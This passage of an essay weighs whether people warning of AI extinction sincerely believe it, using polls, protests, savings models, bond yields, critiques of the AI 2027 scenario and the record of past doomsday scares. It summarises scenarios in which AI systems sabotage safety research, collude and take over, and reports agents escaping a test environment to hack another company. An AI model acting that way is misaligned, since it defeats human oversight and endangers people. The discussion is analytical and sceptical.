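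The public has also done little. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* found few protests against superintelligence, even from a committed minority, despite what people told pollsters. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, but people protest against AI for many reasons, including jobs and data centres.

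So the public looks rather like the 8% in the Maya poll. In a paper published a month after his essay, Levy gives several explanations for such inaction that don't involve make-believe. Some people don't mean what they tell a pollster. In an experiment by Schaffner and Luks that he describes, 15% of Trump voters shown unlabelled photographs of the Trump and Obama inaugurations picked the plainly smaller Trump crowd as the larger. Other respondents have never considered the question and make up an answer on the spot. Both explanations could also apply to some of the Maya 8%, which weakens the essay's example.

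People can also hold a genuine belief that is too vague to act on. Many who accept the theory of evolution couldn't say what it implies about a virus, and leave such matters to scientists. Levy therefore counts an attitude as a candidate for make-believe only if the person sincerely and stably professes it, can plainly see what it calls for, and often fails to act on it. Pizzagate, the theory that prominent Democrats were holding children captive, plainly called for action, because anyone who believed it should have tried to free the children. It is much less obvious what a dentist should do about superintelligence, so her inaction is weak evidence of make-believe. She may have no settled view at all.

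An essayist in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* illustrates Levy's idea better. The essayist had found it easy to treat works about AI catastrophe as intellectual exercises, separate from the rest of one's beliefs. Then a friend who put the risk at 10% said he was considering not saving for retirement. The essayist still finds the threat hard to believe, but describes a physical shock at realising that the figure referred to something that might actually happen.

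### What committed believers have given up

Some people have made personal sacrifices for their views. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing appeared to put most of his family's wealth at risk. After he had refused, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went without food for weeks outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race, and other protesters held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London.

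These acts are hard to explain as unconscious play. They can't show how common sincere belief is, though, because newspapers report hunger strikes but not believers who do nothing. Some sacrifices also bring rewards, such as an audience or the respect of friends.

It is hard to judge the sincerity of people who say AI is dangerous but keep building it. *Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe" in the danger. Most of them stay in their jobs anyway. The race with other companies gives them a coherent reason to stay, but it is also a very convenient reason for people with large salaries. A job in AI safety is similarly hard to interpret, because people who do it are acting on the belief but are also paid to do so.

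### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It got no further than a driveway gate, according to Newell Street's *On AI Doom*. Daniel Moreno-Gama, from Texas, is accused of the attack. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that detectives were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout, and that they thought she might have helped him. At a court appearance in July the judge scheduled his preliminary hearing, and more came out about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet ruled on his guilt.

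Newell Street reports that Moreno-Gama was carrying documents that blamed the leading AI companies for driving humanity towards near-certain extinction, and that he had written a Substack post on the subject a couple of months earlier. It calls the act extreme but the beliefs "not that far out of whack" with those of many leading voices in the field. That similarity doesn't show what caused the attack. The reports establish that the attack happened and that the accused man had a stated grievance, but not whether anyone helped him or how much his state of mind owed to warnings about AI or to illness.

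If he did it for the reason given in his papers, he believed it enough to risk prison. But his case doesn't show how other sincere believers would behave. Most people who fear extinction think it wrong to firebomb someone's house, and hurting one executive would not stop other companies from building the same technology. Ben Woden, who works for a fellowship programme for AI researchers, told an interviewer that he would prefer to "die fighting", then explained that he meant staying in his job as an operations manager, not bombing a data centre.

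### Calm believers and the charge of cosplay

For *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, an article in Asterisk magazine, Ozy Brennan interviewed people who expect superintelligence soon and are relaxed about it. The article quotes Matthew Gray, a board member of a non-profit in the field, who says he was born with one terminal condition, ageing, and has since acquired multiple sclerosis and AI. He doesn't worry much about the sclerosis because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first". Brennan objected that someone whose actuarial table gave her 47 more years would be upset to learn that she had five. The interviewees thought this naive. They said a car or a cancer could always have killed her, so she had been coping with an uncertain lifespan all along, and AI made a familiar problem significantly worse.

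Others had changed their habits a little. One interviewee, Duleba, used to be very careful with money and no longer is. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, recommends drinking the good whiskey.

Velcro City's exasperated blog post about these quotations, *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, calls the interviewees "overgrown children performing a fear they don't really feel". It suggests that real fear of AI can be seen in the people who turn up at town-hall meetings to stop a data centre in their neighbourhood, because frightened people will do things that aren't comfortable. This is close to Levy's test of action, but it looks specifically for action that is uncomfortable.

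But a person can believe in a danger without feeling afraid of it. Gray's calm about his multiple sclerosis doesn't suggest that he doubts the diagnosis. People get used to bad news, and someone who has expected catastrophe for ten years will probably have stopped feeling afraid. The blogger's point about comfort is stronger, since jobs that involve worrying about AI can be quite pleasant.

A reader who commented on Brennan's post put the doubt more carefully. The reader wrote that the changes in these people's lives seemed mundane beside the end of the world, and that many of them were under social pressure to say, and to think, that little time was left. The reader also offered two possible replies, that they might have lacked "social permission" to behave strangely, or that holidays and childcare might be the best use of the time.

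Schwitzgebel's review of Van Leeuwen suggests another reply. A member of an evangelical church said that an electric shock from a coffeemaker was a demon's attack, but also repaired the coffeemaker. Van Leeuwen takes such behaviour as a sign that the person doesn't factually believe in the demon. Schwitzgebel answers that someone who was 75% confident about the demon would also repair the machine, because of the other 25%. We should expect people with partial beliefs to make backup plans. A p(doom) of 10% is a partial belief by definition, and someone who holds it thinks humanity will probably be fine.

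### What a 10% risk should change

A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year, if the risk is the same each year. The chance of surviving any one year is then about 0.9895, and the chance of surviving all ten is 0.9895 to the tenth power, or about 0.9.

Suppose a woman has enough savings and future earnings to spend £30,000 a year for the next forty years. For simplicity, assume that she earns no interest, that nothing else will kill her, and that extinction, if it happens, comes at the end of the tenth year. Assume too, as economists often do, that an extra pound is worth half as much to her when she is spending twice as much. If she gives extinction a 10% chance, she should plan to spend 90% as much in each later year as in each of the first ten. The table shows the result for this and higher risks.

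| Chance of extinction within ten years | Equivalent chance per year | Yearly spending, first ten years | Yearly spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| 10% | about 1% | £32,400 | £29,200 |
| 50% | about 7% | £48,000 | £24,000 |
| 95% | about 26% | £104,300 | £5,200 |

At a 10% risk of extinction, she spends about 8% more for a decade, and if the world survives she lives on about 3% less afterwards. Her saving falls by more than 8%, because the extra spending all comes out of it. The extra spending amounts to some better whiskey and an extra holiday, which an observer would hardly notice without knowing what she would otherwise have spent. On these assumptions, the friend in The Point who thought of giving up his retirement savings over a 10% risk was considering far too large a change.

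At 95% the change should be dramatic. People couldn't follow that row exactly, because no bank will lend against thirty years of future salary. But borrowing limits don't explain why a near-certain believer who has savings would still pay into a pension as before.

People who believe AI may end humanity can still have honest reasons to save for retirement. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which a household's wealth when advanced AI arrives determines how much automated labour it controls. People who expect such AI then have a reason to save heavily beforehand. One of Brennan's interviewees similarly says he wants "options in any future". People may also plan for the futures in which humanity survives because a pension is useful only in those, although that is no reason to ignore the other futures altogether.

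Working to prevent extinction raises a different problem, because the risk is shared. If a campaign of a million people could cut it from 10% to 9%, each member's average contribution would be a millionth of a percentage point. The benefit to humanity might still justify the effort, but a person who cares mainly about herself and her family has almost no reason to join. The Deep Dish's *AI doom* describes how its writer read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016 and accepted the danger. He thought he could contribute little and was glad that clever technical people were working on it. He seems to have believed in the risk but not acted because he had no useful way to help.

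A fairer comparison is with people who learn of a personal risk they can plan around. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, lowers life expectancy to around 60. People who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, according to research cited by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. So people do rearrange their lives when a danger is personal and nearly certain, unlike a one-in-ten danger that everyone shares.

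### The interest-rate test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists, looked for belief in the bond market instead of in individual lives. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. Sigma (σ) measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time, and rho (ρ) measures how heavily they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it.

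People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or to die soon. Fewer savings are then available to lend, so borrowers must pay more. If people discount the future by 1% a year, and each percentage point of growth adds one point to the real interest rate, then growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. With growth still at 2%, a yearly extinction risk of 1% would raise the discount rate to about 2% and the interest rate to about 4%.

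Actual rates were far below 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds averaged 0.7% in 2022, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond at a real rate of minus 2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the idea that transformative AI, meaning AI as momentous as the industrial revolution, would arrive within ten years. If investors were wrong, they were making an enormous mistake, and anyone who knew better could profit from it.

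The evidence for the formula is better on growth than on extinction. Real rates have tended to be higher before periods of faster growth. Nobody has observed a bond market pricing in human extinction, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, rely mainly on individual cases such as Huntington's disease, or Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. The Cold War evidence is confusing, because their original online post cites papers finding that people who feared nuclear war saved less, while their later paper mostly reports the reverse.

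Some objections apply only to the part of the argument about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not really one thing. For example, if growth brings wonderful new products, people may want to save to buy them, and rates need not rise. New products give nobody a reason to save for a time after extinction, so this objection does not affect the extinction part of the argument, as Chow and colleagues note.

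The bigger difficulty is that a 1% yearly risk is too small to detect in interest rates. The real rate on 30-year US bonds rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% by the end of that year, a bigger change than a 1% yearly risk would cause. In the economists' regressions, expected growth accounts for between 1% and 27% of the variation in real rates, and they accept that much else affects rates. Ageing populations, for instance, change how much people save. Even if every investor had adopted Hubinger's estimate of an "above 10%" risk within a decade, the effect might not have been visible in the bond market.

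Bond prices also reflect people's views in proportion to their money, so a few thousand worried researchers could be sincere without moving the market for US government debt. And the figures stop at the end of 2022, before Coxon, *AI 2027* and most of the public debate.

Interest rates can still show that investors don't believe the most extreme forecasts. A 95% chance of extinction within five years works out to about 45% a year, and if investors in general believed that, real rates would have to rise by tens of percentage points. They plainly didn't believe it in 2022. Someone who claims to believe it could take out the longest loan available and spend the money, since she expects never to repay most of it. If she won't, it is fair to ask whether 95% is her real estimate.

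Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares puts them above 95%, according to the magazine Arc. Neither figure comes with a deadline, and their book's argument is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, which they are campaigning to prevent. Spread over fifty years, a 95% risk is about 6% a year. That should still affect how a person saves, but much less than an annual risk of 45% would. Hubinger did give a deadline, but his estimate works out to about 1% a year, so he could believe it and still pay into a pension.

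## Do fictional plots and past false alarms count against the warnings?

Sceptics have two explanations for how so many people could be sincerely worried and still be wrong. One is that the plots of the warnings come from novels and films. The other is that people have spent a century wrongly expecting technology to destroy civilisation.

Much of the argument about fiction concerns one website, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells the story of OpenBrain, an imaginary American company whose AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent within about a year. China steals OpenBrain's model and stays a few months behind. When staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. If it votes against slowing down, AI systems come to run business and government, and in 2030 they kill almost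 everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer kind of AI, and humanity survives.

### The fan fiction charge

In *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, Emily Bender (2025) explains that fan fiction writers borrow characters and a setting from somebody else's work. Because their readers already know that world, they can skip the groundwork and concentrate on one part of the story. *AI 2027* and a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities reminded Bender of this. Both seemed to rely on an imagined world that Nick Bostrom and like-minded writers had laid out earlier, and she suspects that Kokotajlo's team are too immersed in that world to notice.

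She objects that these writers pass their fan fiction off as original non-fiction, and that Kokotajlo's team aimed theirs at policymakers. She has nothing against fan fiction itself, which she says can be excellent. She used to call such documents "bad fan fiction", but now prefers "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" because she isn't a fan and can't judge their quality.

In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland says Kokotajlo's team chose a story partly because readers find one more pressing than an abstract argument, and easier to finish. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the team joke on the website that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus notes flourishes that reminded him of a thriller, such as a troubled president who starts to wonder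 whether the AIs are on his side.

The word "disguised" raises a more serious issue. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* objects that Kokotajlo's team present a short story, with five research appendices, as a forecast based on rigorous modelling. Lifland's account partly supports this. The team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts in the story. But it forecast when AI would automate research, and how quickly superintelligence would follow, only later, when changing the story's dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The year 2027 was therefore not produced by a model, and Lifland says the later forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning.

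On the other hand, the website calls the story "one of many possible futures". According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the team offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario, which is unusual for fiction. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* recommends reading the story both as a forecast and as speculative fiction, which seems about right.

Bender's point about a shared world is harder to answer. People who have read the same books can all overlook the same weak step in an argument, and fiction makes such a step easier to overlook because events in a story can follow one another even if they would not in real life.

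### Film plots

The journalist Timothy B. Lee looks for such weak steps in the Understanding AI article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. He thinks it silly to dismiss a prediction for sounding like science fiction, since talking computers and self-driving cars were science fiction a generation ago. He objects to how simple the plots are. In the film *The Imitation Game*, the codebreaker Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, races back to his machine and breaks the German codes in under three minutes, helped by a team of about six. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and they refined their methods over months.

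Lee finds the same simplifications in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes a turning point at which a system learns to redesign itself and may overtake humanity within days or even minutes. Lee replied in 2024 that AI was already helping to build AI without any such turning point. He counted more than 30 places where Meta had used its Llama models to prepare training data for Llama 3.1, yet the number of people credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1.

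Bostrom's machine is also alone, like a comic-book villain, whereas companies run many copies of a model for many customers. A person with a strong chess program can compete against another chess program, and Lee thinks people with superhuman assistants could similarly defend themselves. Finally, films give machines human personalities, and he suspects this leads people to forecast greedy or ambitious AI. An earlier piece in Communications of the ACM similarly blamed "endless Hollywood blockbusters" for the idea that robots are a "they" with opinions about us.

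Events since 2024 have only partly matched Lee's expectations. AI has taken over more of the work of AI research, but gradually, as he expected. His example about motives has held up less well. He imagined a science chatbot that suggested hacking somebody's data centre to finish an experiment sooner, and thought there would be no reason to give it the power to do so. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. This supports some elements of *AI 2027*, which predicted that agents would become good hackers, but it isn't evidence that an AI system would want to kill everyone or be able to.

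The complaint about a lone villain applies mostly to older scenarios. Lee himself mentions Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, who imagine people slowly losing control to billions of AI systems. In the scenario by Kokotajlo's team, an American and a Chinese system secretly make a deal. A personal AI assistant is a good defence only if it acts in its owner's interest, and copies of one model are likely to share its faults.

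Critics also point to the plot's origin in fiction. Howard's *Apocalyptomania* traces the fear of an AI apocalypse to *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's century-old play about a robot revolt. But rejecting a prediction because a novelist made it first is another case of the genetic fallacy. Jules Verne wrote about a crew who left Florida to travel around the moon about a hundred years before NASA sent one.

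Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist who also writes science fiction, makes a better objection in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and then describe everyone's death in two or three vague paragraphs. He also rejects the usual comparison with losing at chess, because hauling materials around the physical world takes a long time and a worldwide attack would be very hard to prepare in secret. This second objection matters more than any resemblance to a film, since the ordinary argument for extinction relies on the chess comparison.

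Lifland replies that the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals. The biological weapon is only one way it could happen. The systems in the story also wait until their own robots and factories can keep them going without people. This partly answers Kaveh's objection, because slow construction doesn't stop a system with plenty of time, and secrecy is easier for whoever runs the security services. But the scenario then depends almost entirely on people handing over control beforehand and not taking it back.

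### Why detail misleads

A detailed story is less probable than a vague one, because every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, but it often feels more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the year ahead. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off, and gave a higher figure, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and so made it easier to imagine.

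The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a story has five steps: somebody builds superintelligence, its goals differ from ours, people put it in charge, nobody manages to take control back, and it kills everyone. If a reader thinks each step is 80% likely, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. She might still finish the story convinced of the ending because each step seemed likely.

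This calculation assumes that each 80% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. If she meant the chance of each step separately, she can multiply the figures only if the steps are independent. Steps that tend to occur together could have a joint chance as high as 80%. The calculation also covers only this one story, and people who fear extinction say the risk doesn't depend on any single one.

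Suppose AI might cause extinction in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance. One system might seize power, people might slowly lose control to many systems, or somebody might use AI to make a weapon. The chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves about a 27% chance of extinction.

Real routes to extinction are unlikely to be independent, because they all require somebody to build very powerful AI. If that has a 50% chance, and each of three routes then has a 20% chance, each route is still 10% likely overall, but the chance that at least one happens falls from 27% to about 24%. If powerful AI has only a 20% chance, and each route then has a 50% chance, the combined chance is about 18%. If the routes always succeeded or failed together, it would be 10%. People can also invent extra routes as easily as extra plot details.

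Lifland's word "overdetermined" means that many routes lead to the same outcome, but it applies only to the final stage. A system in charge of everything may have dozens of ways to kill people, but it must first exist, have the wrong goals and get into that position. The five-step calculation is the better guide to those earlier steps.

He accepts that the details of *AI 2027* are unlikely. For example, the team had to give its AIs some goal, and he recalls that they thought the one they chose was only 10% or 20% likely. He also says that a writer who always picks the most likely next step ends up with a story that is too calm. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the best guess for any particular month is that nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over 30 months is about 60%. Lifland now thinks the team should perhaps have included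 more surprises, even though critics would have criticised each one.

### What the title year meant, and how the predictions have scored

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their story, AI 2027, as their best guess and say they aimed for "predictive accuracy". They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They compare the task with predicting how a third world war would go.

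*AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings about its title. Its forecasters didn't know when anyone would build AI that matches people in all areas. When they published, 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think the event will probably happen after it. At the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of the futures they considered would be slower.

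In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared 15 numerical predictions from their own story with events and concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%, but nearly half concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. They had expected the best AI to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted for the leading company, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The leading American companies were also much closer together than in the story.

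With more data, they raised the score to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

Then the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated in November that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The story reaches that level five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

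The estimate is loose, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The news supported the 2025 story but counted against the forecasting model that the team had built since. In August, even the model's most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. The team's dates also moved later during 2025 and then earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

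Forecasters may judge their own predictions too kindly, but others have reached similar views. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the project and expected slower progress, thought the scenario far-fetched in 2025. A year later, it found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved this in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 also held up surprisingly well.

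None of these scores covers the part of the story in which people die. AI Futures Project says April 2027 is the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The team's role-playing exercises starting from that date end in many ways. Sometimes the AI follows human intentions, sometimes it doesn't, and in a few cases the players start a world war.

Even the acceleration may be weaker evidence than it looks. Karthik Tadepalli had largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that takes years to collect, and METR's report doesn't cover that. The early chapters have been accurate enough to make Kokotajlo's team worth listening to about the pace of AI, but somebody who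 expected rapid progress and no catastrophe would have made many of the same predictions.

### How a technological doomsday rises and fades

A Scientific American column once made the argument from false alarms by citing the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". According to algon33's *the doomers were right*, Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful case in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026.

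Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before 1918. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took almost no notice. The First World War changed that. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told the British parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In Landau-Taylor's account, one fear has followed another since then.

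| Period | What people feared | What followed, according to Landau-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| After 1918 | Ever more destructive weapons | The Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, and the ruined cities recovered |
| After 1945 | Nuclear bombs destroying every city | Experts realised that this would not end the world |
| 1950s | Fallout from cobalt bombs | Nobody built any |
| From 1968 | Overpopulation and famine | Food became more abundant |
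| From 1972 | Exhaustion of metals and fuels | Both became more abundant |
| From 1972 | Pollution poisoning the planet | Wealthy countries cleaned up |
| 1980s | Nuclear winter, as soot blocks the sun | The models did badly against evidence, and the Cold War ended |
| From the late 1980s | Warming that makes Earth uninhabitable | Public interest has faded since about 2021 |

He thinks these fears follow a pattern. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser arguments but stating their assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread this scenario without the assumptions. The public gradually loses interest over the next twenty or thirty years. Hardly anybody announces that the danger is over, and often nobody has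 refuted the original argument.

He thinks the weak point is always the jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". His example of a caveat that careful people include and audiences forget is an earlier wording of the note about the title of *AI 2027*, which gave the team's medians as 2028 to 2032. The AI version reached the public after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If it follows his timetable, people will tire of it between 2042 and 2052, whether or not anyone has made AI safe by then.

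Landau-Taylor attributes the pattern to demand for such predictions. Since the world wars, he argues, people in the West have believed that it is human nature to destroy ourselves with technology, and they want a story that fits this belief. This resembles Levy's remarks about people enjoying prophecies, except that Landau-Taylor thinks many people believe the predictions and some give up having children or saving for retirement. But he doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He writes that each prediction has its own reasoning, "which should be evaluated apart from the broader trend", and that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918.

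### Were they all false alarms?

Baldwin predicted that the next war would destroy European civilisation, but European civilisation survived it. The nuclear predictions haven't been tested in this way, because they were about what would follow a large nuclear war and there hasn't been one. Civilisation's survival since 1945 therefore can't show that they were wrong. Warnings about superintelligence are also conditional, since they concern what happens if somebody builds it.

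Scientists also dispute Landau-Taylor's interpretation of nuclear winter. He points out that smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere in 2017 and cleared faster than the models implied. But climate modellers also noticed that sunlight had heated the smoke and lifted it higher, as their theory requires. Whether climate change belongs on the list depends on which prediction one counts. Landau-Taylor says scientists projected substantial disruption, which activists, reporters and novelists turned into predictions of a planet too hot to live on. The popular version looks false, but he still expects the warming that scientists projected to cause moderate problems unless new technology prevents it.

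Some dangers shrank because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor says that wealthy countries made industry install filters and treat its waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. He credits the ordinary working of industry for these changes, but he also says that governments required them. Warnings that led to such rules were useful, even though they now look like failed predictions. This defence doesn't cover everything in the table. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, published in 1968, forecast famines in the 1970s, too soon for any new policy to prevent them by slowing population growth.

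Another problem with counting failed predictions is that nobody can look back on the extinction of humanity, so anyone who examines the record will find that it has never happened. If 1,000 civilisations each faced ten dangers, with a 20% chance of extinction from each, about 107 would survive all ten. Historians in all of those would find that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong.

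Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Suppose there are also 1,000 civilisations that face no danger. About 90% of the 1,107 or so left at the end are then safe ones, so a survivor who might be in any of the remaining civilisations has good reason to feel reassured. But some philosophers think she should reason only about the history of her own world. They say its survival is no evidence either way, because she wouldn't be there to ask if it had been destroyed.

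This puzzle applies only to extinction. A disaster that killed half of humanity would have left survivors to record it, and so would the collapse of civilisation, which most of the predictions in the table were about. Technology hasn't caused anything on that scale since 1918. If modern inventions often came close to killing everyone, we would expect some of them to have caused disasters nearly that large.

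### Which past cases count

Even if we accept every failure, the record doesn't bring the risk down to zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With ten failed predictions, s is 0 and n is 10, so the chance that the eleventh comes true is 1/12, or about 8%. That is not far below the "above 10%" chance that Evan Hubinger gave for extinction within a decade.

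Nobody should take the 8% literally, because the rule treats every past case as equally relevant and assumes at the outset that any success rate is as likely as any other. With no past cases, it gives a new doomsday prediction a 50% chance of coming true, which is absurdly high. Ten failures divide that by six, to about 8%. Someone who starts at 1%, and gives that starting guess the same weight as Laplace gives his 50%, would also divide by six and end up at about 0.17%. The failures are therefore a reason to lower one's estimate, but the result depends heavily on the starting guess.

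It depends even more on the reference class, meaning the set of past cases with which one compares the new one.

| Past cases | Number | Came true | Laplace's estimate for the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scares about new things, from coffee to television (an illustrative hundred) | 100 | 0 | about 1% |
| The fears in Landau-Taylor's history, counted separately | 8 | 0 | 10% |
| The same fears, grouped as "war" and "industry" | 2 | 0 | 25% |
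| Other kinds of human that shared the world with *Homo sapiens* | 3 | 3 | 80% |

The eight fears give 10% or 25% depending only on how one groups them. The last row counts the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*, which all died out around the time our species spread or later. Researchers still disagree about how much we were to blame, and three cases are very few, but the comparison is no sillier than the one with coffee. Astral Codex Ten's reply to the coffee argument suggests that the argument is meant to remind people of a long list of panics that came to nothing. A list of species that met a cleverer competitor would remind them of extinctions instead.

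Williams starts from "default scepticism", because enormous changes rarely happen and a claim that one will arrive within a few years needs unusually good evidence. He thinks this starting point is sound, but says he knows of no decisive sceptical argument. At most, he says, such arguments show that AI will transform the world more slowly and less completely than its believers expect.

People who see AI as one more invention will choose a row near the top of the table, and people who see it as a new kind of agent will choose the bottom row. They disagree about what AI is, and counting past predictions would not settle that.

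## Do AI companies profit from talk of extinction?

The idea that AI is a new kind of agent, rather than one more invention, also suits the companies that sell it. A product that might outwit humanity sounds very valuable, and critics suspect this is why the companies talk about the danger so much.

The suspicion that warnings can promote a product began with products other than AI. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a product's inflated claims. Someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds, for example, accepts that the app works extremely well. Vinsel was worried that such critics advertised for companies by accident. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the columnist Brian Merchant accused the companies themselves, arguing in the Los Angeles Times that AI start-ups wanted people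 to be afraid of their products.

### How critics think the warnings pay

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings about the dangers of their own products "doom trolling". He imagines the Ford Motor Company publishing a slick paper about the chance that its F-150 trucks will soon burst into flames. In this scenario, Ford says it regrets the danger but can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport wrote the piece after Anthropic published a report on AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He wants AI companies to explain what their products are good for, justify the costs and promise not to endanger anyone's existence.

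The Ford story is absurd because such a paper would stop people from buying the truck. Anyone who thinks extinction warnings sell AI has to explain why AI's customers and investors react differently. The usual explanation, which Serazio gives, is that danger is a sign of an AI's power, whereas a truck's tendency to catch fire is just a defect.

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, says a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. He also lists other incentives for such warnings. They are an easy way to get attention, and they let a company present itself as the safe alternative to its reckless competitors. They can also persuade governments to put heavy rules on those competitors, including the ones that give their models away, which creates business for anyone who sells help with following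 the rules.

Ng also describes how people could become alarmist without lying. A researcher says something mild about the dangers of AI, gets praise for it and says something stronger next time. She then feels obliged to stick to the position she has taken in public. Ng doesn't say how often this happens. He concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says this is why he prefers to argue about policies. He also declares his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

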